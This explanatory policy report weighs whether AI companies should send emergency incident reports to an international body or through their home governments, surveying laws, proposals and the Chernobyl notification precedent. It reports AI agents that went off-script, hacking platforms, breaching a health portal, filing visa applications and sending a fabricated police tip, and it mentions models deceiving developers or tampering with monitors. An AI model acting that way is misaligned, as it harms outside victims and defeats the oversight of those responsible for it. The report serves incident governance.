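# Should AI companies report emergencies directly to an international body or through their home governments?

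## Who receives AI incident reports today

AI incident reporting means notifying an authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. Most reports would come from frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and from cloud providers, which rent out the computing power on which developers train and run those models. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that make some reports compulsory. Under each law, companies report to an office of the government that passed it. If the harm falls outside that government's territory, it remains an open question whether the company should warn an international body itself or leave the warning to its own government.

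A company based in one country may run an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser) on computers in a second country, and the agent may damage a hospital network in a third. The home state is where the reporting company has its headquarters or main establishment. The host state is where the data centre or other infrastructure involved is located. An affected state is any state whose people, systems or territory the incident harms or threatens, and there may be dozens. When an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the home state was the United States and the affected state was Australia.

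A home government can summon the company's managers and demand its documents, and a host government can have the machines on its territory switched off. An affected state may be able to do neither. It can disconnect and patch its own systems and alert its hospitals, but only once it knows something is wrong.

### Three routes for a warning

Direct reporting means that a company notifies an alerting body without first asking its home government to review or approve the notice. An alerting body is an existing or proposed international organisation that would receive, assess and pass on warnings of serious AI incidents. The home government cannot delay the notice, though the company may still inform it afterwards.

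Under home-state routing, the company reports only to its home government. Officials there decide how much, if anything, to tell the alerting body or other states, and they may add intelligence that the company lacks.

In parallel notification, the company sends the same notice to its home government and the alerting body at the same time. The government can still comment, correct or object, but the alerting body already has the notice.

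### What a company would report

The events at issue are loss of control over an agent, a breach of outside systems, theft of a model, and dangerous misuse. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies gave loss of control an official definition when they published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents. The agencies were the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the electronic intelligence service NSA (National Security Agency). According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or human oversight of it. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outside parties and the manipulation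 of physical machinery. They also define a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Most breaches of outside systems so far have resulted from lost control. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts his own tally above 80. He writes that about half the incidents reached an outside party. He sells security services to potential victims, so the higher figure deserves some caution, but the disclosed cases alone show that developers' tests regularly affect outsiders.

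Model theft means stealing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The thief can then run the model without the developer's safeguards in any country with enough computers. An example of dangerous misuse is a customer getting expert help from a model to make a biological weapon.

These categories are hard to tell apart in the first hours. The US agencies count a break-in by an AI agent as a control incident if the agent acted unprompted, but not if it followed a hostile prompt injection (commands hidden in material that the agent reads), because they treat that agent as instructed. The damage to the victim is the same in both cases, and the company may need days to establish the cause. A reporting rule that depends on the cause therefore encourages delay, which is a reason to let companies send a first notice before they know the cause.

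### What a developer sees and what a cloud provider sees

A developer that runs its own agent can record all of the agent's reasoning, outputs and tool calls. The October practices recommend monitoring the model, the software harness it acts through, the host machine and the network. They also recommend that developers keep weights, intermediate checkpoints, logs and rejected tool calls for investigators. With these records, the developer can work out what the agent was trying to do and whether anyone told it to, which hardly anyone else can do.

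A developer may hold records of an incident that nobody has read. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and according to TechRadar it went unnoticed for 72 days. Incidents can also happen in tests that the developer isn't running. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a run at an outside laboratory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, logged across ten of its own evaluation runs. If a thief copies a model's weights to other machines, the developer's monitoring doesn't cover anything the copy does.

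A cloud provider has different evidence, such as accounts, credentials, machines and traffic. When an AI vendor hosts an agent for a customer, according to TechRadar's columnist, the vendor holds the record of the agent's behaviour and the customer holds the audit logs of the cloud and identity systems. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, reports that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised agent actions. A provider might therefore see a customer's machines probing a foreign power company without being able to tell whether the cause is a runaway agent, a criminal or a hired security tester.

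Saul (2026), who heads Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, advises organisations in *Incident response preparation AI systems* to catalogue the service accounts and keys their AI systems use before an incident occurs, map where data flows, and record where a compromise could be mistaken for normal behaviour. This advice also suggests that a provider's responders need information from customers to interpret infrastructure logs.

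An agent that can tamper with its own monitors may be unable to reach cloud logs, because another system writes them. For this reason, TechRadar's columnist would treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and look for evidence elsewhere. A cloud provider may also be the only company able to notice a stolen model running on rented machines. For a warning, the developer is the better source on what happened and why, and the provider can help establish where and when.

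### Existing duties

Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body or authority. The second definition largely excludes reports to an international organisation, which matches current law.

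Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines measured in days.

In the United States, the reporting duties come from individual states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same starting date for Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July. The Illinois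 General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the Senate text from May that replaced the whole bill, sets a later date of 1 January 2028 for the safety framework that large developers must publish and for their yearly outside audit, but not for incident reports. Of these three state duties, only California's is in force as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Status |
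|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident: death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, serious harm to property | Without undue delay | Binding since August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, for signatories |
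| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
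| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | No single office named in press accounts | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Demand of 9 October 2026, no stated penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Affected parties; centres at NIST and NSA | Control incidents and near-misses | No fixed period | Voluntary since 16 October 2026 |

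The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template. They cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A critical safety incident, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines it, is any of these:

- access to, alteration of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
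- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass
- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. A theft of model weights with no casualties would not qualify on that ground, although an early warning would be most useful at that stage. Fischer and Presta judge that no agent breakout so far has clearly met the threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research institute GovAI, notes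 that California officials said the same of the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes also cover near-misses.

The definition does not limit the deaths or damage to the United States, so a state office in California could be the first government office anywhere to learn of an emergency on another continent. But under the text of SB 53 at Counsel Stack, a legal database, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before doing so. Illinois' list of recipients is also entirely domestic. New York's office may, at its discretion, share reports with "other governmental entities", a phrase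 that might cover a foreign ministry but does not mention one. All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The yearly public summaries, which begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

The 24-hour rule is less specific about who receives the report. A developer that discovers an imminent risk to life must tell "an authority" whose jurisdiction suits the nature of the incident. A lawyer could argue that this includes the police of an affected state. But none of the three laws requires developers to notify those police, and a company under pressure would probably call the authorities it knows.

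Fischer and Presta point out that the Hugging Face hack arguably fell outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act had a duty to report near-misses, a way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, or a way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible.

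These rules largely leave out cloud providers. The state laws bind whoever trains a frontier model, and Article 55 binds the model's provider, so a company that only rents out the computers doesn't have to report incidents under either. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) describes a proposed US rule that would have required cloud providers to tell the government about foreign customers who trained AI models on their services, but not to report incidents.

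Elsewhere, existing regulators receive AI incident reports through channels that governments built for other purposes. For example, according to The Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), South Korea has since 1 October required certain providers to report cybersecurity incidents within 24 hours, and India's telecommunications regulator has drafted guidelines under which network operators would report serious AI incidents to it. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

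### The US federal demand of October 2026

Fischer and Presta observe that no federal law clearly requires American companies to report a breakout. The White House has tried to fill this gap with public statements. On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. Five days later, after Anthropic had disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications through a State Department website, Axios reported a statement from the Force calling on companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm.

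The statement described notification as a national security duty, not an option. It added that the administration would not tolerate late reports, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the Turkish agency Anadolu, adds that reporting on the statement identified no way to monitor compliance. The statement specified no penalties, whereas New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. On 17 October, Clayton said the Force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Force's recommendations are due 120 days after its creation, at the start of February 2027.

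Under the agencies' practices of 16 October, a company that has met its legal obligations should also voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with two government centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. It should notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems the agent used only to reach another target. A victim may well be abroad, so a developer that followed this advice would send some warnings across borders without waiting for a government to forward them. But because the advice covers parties that an agent has already reached, it does little for a state that the same agent could reach next.

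### The EU AI Office and the missing global recipient

AI companies already report to governments other than their own. OpenAI, an American company, told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack without having to go through the US government. The Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an inquiry. New York's law will also require reports from foreign firms, since it covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. These cases weaken the claim that a company can report an emergency only to its home government, because a legislature can demand reports from any company with access to its market.

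The AI Office is still a poor substitute for an international alerting body. It is an EU regulator, and it can demand information because member states have agreed to a binding law that gives it power over models on the European market. Brazil and Indonesia have no seat in its governance and no right to its reports. Even within the EU, governments prefer a national first point of contact for related kinds of report. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a position that would replace a proposed EU-wide portal for cybersecurity and data incidents with an entry point in each country, according to The Legal 500. The EU's cybersecurity agency would maintain only an information point, and there would be measures to coordinate cross-border notices. This is a negotiating position, and it concerns laws other than the AI Act.

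As of early December 2026, no global body has a publicly known mandate to receive AI incident reports from companies. Several proposals would create one. The United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, but it connects the two governments. A developer that wanted to warn twenty affected states would have to find the right office in each. When OpenAI warned Australia about the Medicare breach, it emailed a general public inbox.

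## The case for direct reporting

If an alerting body had existed, OpenAI could have sent its Medicare warning to on-duty staff who knew whom to call in the Australian government. Supporters of direct reporting want companies to be able to do this without waiting for the US government. They argue that the company learns of an emergency first, that other states may need the warning before the home government has finished reviewing it, and that the home government has its own reasons to withhold it. The alerting body therefore needs a source that the home government doesn't control.

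A developer holds its own agent's logs, so it is usually the first to know what the agent did, though not always the first to know that something has happened. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its platform on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In those four days, Hugging Face could have warned others, while OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. An alerting body that wanted early warnings would have to accept them from victims and cloud providers as well as from developers.

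Before a home government passes a report on, its officials will ask whether the report is accurate, whether it reveals an unpatched flaw or an intelligence source, and whether the company has broken the law. An affected state needs much less information to act. To block an attacker or take a hospital system offline, its technicians need to know what the agent does and which systems it targets, and that information becomes less useful by the hour while an attack is spreading. Supporters conclude that a short technical notice shouldn't wait for a long political review. The argument is weaker for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, because a day of review does little harm and a hasty notice to dozens of governments could leak to attackers.

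### The home government's conflict of interest

The home government's stake in what other states learn is a stronger reason for direct reporting than speed, since the government could fix delays by reviewing reports faster. News of an incident can hurt a national company's sales and its lead over foreign rivals. The government's own armed forces or spies may use the same model, and they may want to keep the weakness secret or exploit it themselves. Admitting that a national company's AI agent broke into a foreign ministry also invites demands for compensation. Even officials acting in good faith may delay a report for these reasons, because an official who would rather wait can nearly always find something that needs more study.

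Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American AI companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The block covered testing rather than emergencies, so it doesn't prove that Washington would suppress a warning about an attack under way, but it did keep information with an obvious safety use from a close ally. On commercial motives, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, recalls in IPS Journal that President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2021 deal on a global minimum corporate tax, which benefited large technology companies. In October, the administration demanded immediate disclosure of incidents to itself but didn't promise to tell anyone else.

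Chernobyl is the best-known case of a government withholding a warning. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The case also shows a limit of direct reporting, because the Soviet state ran the plant and the operator could not act independently of it. An AI company that depends on government contracts or is partly owned by the state may be just as unwilling to send a notice that its government dislikes.

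Supporters of direct reporting can point to precedents for using sources that a home government doesn't control. The World Health Organization follows up disease reports from unofficial sources, and companies that explore the deep seabed must themselves notify the International Seabed Authority of incidents that threaten serious environmental harm. Because companies have their own interests, the international body would need to guard against false or self-serving reports, but it would no longer depend on one government's choice of what to pass on. This argument justifies taking away the home government's power to block a report, but not keeping that government uninformed.

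### Who has proposed an international recipient

The most explicit proposal came from scientists in an open letter of 13 October 2026. Around 400 researchers from 34 countries called for an international body that would set containment standards for AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, CNA reports. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, which relays ABC News Australia and gives an earlier count of signatories, adds that companies should report incidents to this body. The body doesn't exist yet, and the press accounts mention no deadline and no rule on whether a home government may review a report first.

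The scientists' registry is also meant to help people learn from past incidents, and the scientists want it to become public eventually. Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, compares the proposal to independent investigations of air accidents, from which the aviation industry learns. A registry can serve this purpose months after an incident, but to warn affected states in time, the same body would also need duty officers and an up-to-date list of national contacts.

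Three weeks earlier, at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Bengio had called for a shared reporting mechanism and a common definition of AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), two executives whose companies would have to send the reports supported similar ideas. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could share emerging threats. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. In Xinhua's account, none of the four said who should receive the reports or whether they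 should go through a government, so all of their proposals are compatible with reporting through home governments.

Finland and Norway launched a joint call on 21 September with eighteen other states and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This is a weaker commitment than the proposal for an international agency that commentators often describe. The call doesn't mention receiving incident reports as one of the institution's functions. It asks governments and regional organisations for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and asks companies for safety protocols, testing and independent evaluation. The most natural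 reading is that governments would report to each other, which leaves open whether companies would report directly or through their governments.

The institution's form is also undecided. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN but doesn't want to lose states that dislike the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which draws on Politico. Norway's prime minister would welcome action by the G7 and the G20. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it at its launch. In IPS Journal, the former OECD official argues that the proposal should add mandatory risk registries and an emergency mechanism.

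Companies signed the Paris declaration of 9 November alongside states. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six states but ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI. The Élysée counted seven companies whose executives attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

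The Paris signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents "between companies and government, between governments or between AI companies". That list does not include an international body. The signatories also agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", which does not commit them to creating one. The declaration's coverage of "material precursor signals of serious harm" is more useful to supporters of direct reporting, because the American state laws mostly apply only after somebody has been hurt.

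The EU's AI Act may be enough for the EU, but it doesn't help affected states elsewhere. Some officials see no need for a new system. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems.

### The OECD's Hiroshima framework

AI companies already send one kind of report to an intergovernmental body, the OECD. In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima Process, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Participating companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, secure their models, govern themselves and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. When it released its first review of the answers in September 2025, 20 organisations had taken part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google,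 Microsoft and OpenAI.

Under the OECD framework, companies describe their risk practices, including how they would deal with an incident. The framework gives them no procedure for raising an alarm during one and does not require the OECD to warn affected states. The answers are also public, so companies send only what they are happy for competitors and journalists to read. Still, the framework shows that developers can deal directly with an intergovernmental body without a treaty. The OECD might be able to host an emergency contact point sooner than governments could found a new organisation, although China, India and Brazil are not members and might not trust it with their warnings.

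### Three legal forms

Direct reporting could begin as a voluntary inbox. An international organisation would publish a secure contact point, staff it around the clock and tell companies who would see their notices. This would require some money and the agreement of the organisation's members, but no treaty or new national law. The Paris signatories could set one up as the mechanism they have agreed to explore. But a company could ignore the inbox whenever a report would be embarrassing, and Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris declaration, might never take part. Companies that used the inbox would still be bound by customer contracts, privacy law, export controls and official secrecy.

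National laws could remove some of those obstacles. A legislature could allow companies to notify a named international body without prior approval, and declare that doing so in good faith breaches no duty of confidentiality. One country can do this without waiting for others, and a US law would cover most of the leading developers. Existing information-sharing laws do not always protect companies that share information abroad. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, as passed in 2015, protected companies from lawsuits for sharing data on cyber threats with the federal government and each other, but it excluded foreign powers as recipients. A law on AI incidents would therefore have to name the international body expressly. The company would still decide whether to report, but its lawyers would have one less reason to advise waiting.

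A treaty could make direct reporting compulsory. Treaties normally bind states, so each member would have to pass a law that requires companies under its jurisdiction to report and punishes those that don't. Competitors would then face the same duty, and no company would look worse than its rivals merely because it was more honest. But the treaty would need the consent of the companies' home states, which have the most to lose from it.

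The former OECD official replies that governments can move quickly when they want to, as they did when they created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989. These examples support the claim about speed, but not the case for direct reporting. Under the Task Force's standards, banks report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence unit in their own country, so governments that copied this model would have AI companies report to their home governments.

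### Would companies stay silent?

The most practical objection to direct reporting is that companies won't use it. A company that reports an emergency reveals to regulators, customers and claimants' lawyers that it lost control of its product. If the alerting body forwards the notice to thirty governments, the company may face investigations in thirty countries. Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) reports that the signatories of the scientists' letter described some of the recent incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A company that reported such an incident to their proposed body would be giving evidence of its own carelessness to an organisation that would also set the safety standards and eventually publish the record.

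Aviation regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when American pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the authority that could suspend their licences. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore had NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, collect the reports. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The AI equivalent would be to separate the office that receives warnings from the one that judges companies. Confidentiality would have to be looser than in aviation, because an affected state needs to know which systems are in danger and how the attack works, and it may have to question the developer. The alerting body could therefore keep the company's name from the public, but not always from the states it warns.

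A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from certain consequences if it reports an incident. Under a narrow safe harbour, courts and regulators couldn't use the notice itself as proof of fault, but victims could still sue over the incident and prove their case with other evidence. A broader one would also waive fines for the incident. The narrow version is easier to defend, because reporting an incident shouldn't free a company from compensating a foreign hospital it harmed. To keep the protection, the company would have to report promptly, correct its errors and preserve its logs.

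The legal form of a reporting channel limits what anyone can promise the companies that use it. The operator of a voluntary inbox can offer confidentiality, but only states can restrict what their courts and regulators do with a notice. An American safe harbour wouldn't bind an Australian judge, so full protection would require a treaty or matching laws in many countries. The Paris signatories' policy makers recognised the need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. But they didn't say whether a company that reports an incident should be treated more leniently than one that hides it.

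Companies have voluntarily disclosed some incidents since July 2026, and two chief executives asked the Security Council for better reporting. But asking for better reporting commits a company to little, and a company that discloses an incident after containing it can choose its words and timing. It has much less control over a notice sent in the first hours, when it may not know how bad the damage is. Safe harbours for early notice and penalties for silence both give companies more reason to report. Employees can also make it riskier for a company to hide an incident if they can report it safely, and the Paris policy makers committed themselves to confidential channels for whistleblowers. If reporting were voluntary, the alerting body would probably receive reports of incidents that were going to become public anyway. To learn of incidents that companies would rather hide, it would need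 them to be legally required to report.

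## The case for reporting through the home government

A legal duty to report needs a government to impose it and to punish companies that ignore it. Supporters of reporting through the home government argue that the same government should receive the reports, because someone has to do more than issue a warning: they must secure the evidence, stop the AI agent and answer to other countries for the damage. An international alerting body could only ask the company to cooperate.

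### What a home government can do with a report

A company's first notice includes only what the company chose to disclose. Its home government can get the rest by subpoena or search warrant, question engineers under oath and order a cloud provider to keep records it would otherwise delete. Courts can also let officials act directly on the machines. In April 2021, for example, a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove attackers' back doors from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers across the United States without asking the owners first. No international organisation has powers like these, and states are unlikely to grant them.

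Privacy law gives cloud providers another reason to report to their home government first. Under the US Stored Communications Act, a provider that believes someone's life is in danger may disclose the contents of a customer's account to American authorities. This emergency exception doesn't cover foreign governments or international organisations. A provider that found plans for an imminent attack in a customer's files could show them to the FBI at once, but it would need another legal ground to send them to an international alerting body. A notice that left out the customer's data would avoid this obstacle.

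A useful warning may also describe a flaw that other attackers could exploit. A home government can send the technical details to the few states under attack, a vaguer notice to the rest, and nothing to any state it expects to misuse the information. Supporters of direct reporting object to this discretion, since it is hard to let officials withhold dangerous details without giving them some room to withhold embarrassing ones.

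The case for reporting through the home government is strongest when an incident involves rival powers. An intrusion by a runaway agent can look like an attack by the state it comes from. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A company can't give that assurance, because it doesn't know what its country's intelligence services are doing and the other side might suspect it of covering for them. But a hospital in Brazil needs to know which systems to disconnect more than it needs to know Washington's intentions, and the developer can tell it which ones.

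A state also commits itself when it sends a notice, in a way that a company does not. If the notice proves false, other states can demand compensation or stop sharing their own warnings, and they can ask follow-up questions of officials they already deal with. A company risks fines and lost customers, but it can also go bankrupt. Recipients may therefore be more willing to act on a government's notice when a false alarm would be expensive, such as when they would have to shut down a port. The drawback is that officials who must stand behind a notice will want to check it more thoroughly before sending it.

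Finally, an international body that takes reports directly from companies may lose the support of their governments. The United States opposed a global regulatory body at the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). If American companies could report without going through Washington, the United States might stay out of the body or forbid its companies to use it. A body that took reports only from governments would be more likely to keep its members,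 but it would learn only what they were willing to tell it.

### The 1986 nuclear notification convention

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the clearest model of reporting through the home government. Governments adopted it at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it came into force a month later. It covers accidents at sites including reactors, fuel plants and waste stores if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety.

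After such an accident, the state responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected. It can contact those states itself or go through the IAEA. The first notice needs only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The notifying state must then promptly supply whatever available information would help other states to limit the harm:

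- the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the quantity, composition and other general characteristics of the release
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of environmental monitoring
- the protective measures that it has taken or planned outside the site.

The notifying state must update this information as the emergency develops and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected states. The IAEA passes the notification on to its members, to other states that may be affected and to relevant international organisations. Each state names a point of contact, an early version of a national focal point, which must be available around the clock.

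The plant operator has no role in this exchange and reports to its own regulator under national law. The duty falls on the state even when the accident happens at a private company's plant, because the convention covers facilities of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". In 1986, governments owned many of the world's nuclear plants, so a separate duty for operators would often have added little. A government deciding whether to keep children indoors also needs weather forecasts, readings from a national monitoring network and details of evacuations, and an operator may have none of these.

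AI differs from nuclear power on this last point. Most of what an affected state needs after an AI incident is in the logs of the developer and the cloud provider, so much of the home government's notice would repeat what the company had told it. The convention's two-stage notice would still suit AI well, because a state can raise the alarm before anyone has established the cause and send the details later.

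Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Its members share lessons from operating their plants and review each other's safety, largely in confidence, but states still have the duty to warn one another.

### Chernobyl and the convention's weak point

On the morning of 28 April 1986, two days after the Chernobyl explosion, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. When measurements and wind patterns pointed to the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow whether there had been an accident, and officials denied knowing of one. That evening, Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences. The authorities had judged the danger serious enough to evacuate tens of thousands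 of people from the nearby town of Pripyat the previous afternoon, a full day before they told anyone abroad.

The Soviet government had the powers that supporters of reporting through the home government value. It could seize evidence, close the Chernobyl plant and speak for the country, but it still kept quiet about the accident. Supporters reply that governments wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident to prevent such silence. The Soviet Union was among its first signatories. A member state that hides a serious accident today breaks a specific promise, and its neighbours can hold it to that promise, which Sweden could not do when Chernobyl happened in 1986.

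This remedy is incomplete, because the state where an accident happens also judges whether it is serious enough to report. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. No government reported an accident that explained it. Masson and colleagues (2019), a large group of radiation scientists, traced the cloud to the southern Urals and identified Russia's Mayak nuclear complex as the likely source. Russia denied this. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the duty to notify may never have applied. Still, the convention gave other states no way to establish what had happened.

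States could evade a duty to notify more easily under a similar treaty for AI than they can for nuclear accidents. A government that hides a large radioactive release has to expect that foreign monitors will detect it. The theft of a model leaves no trace in other countries until somebody uses the copy, and the victim of an intrusion may not be able to tell where it came from.

### The US–China incident channel

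At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that the United States and China would set up a government-to-government channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments described the outcome in similar terms, according to The Straits Times. Each country would notify the other when an incident reached the level of a national security risk, reports Curi (2026) in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*.

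The two leaders have agreed on little beyond the existence of the channel. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet on the summit doesn't define an incident. The US proposed the national security threshold in the talks before the summit, and neither government has published it as an agreed rule. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. The choice of office matters a great deal because a technical office could discuss how to block an agent, while a diplomatic or military office would be better placed to explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

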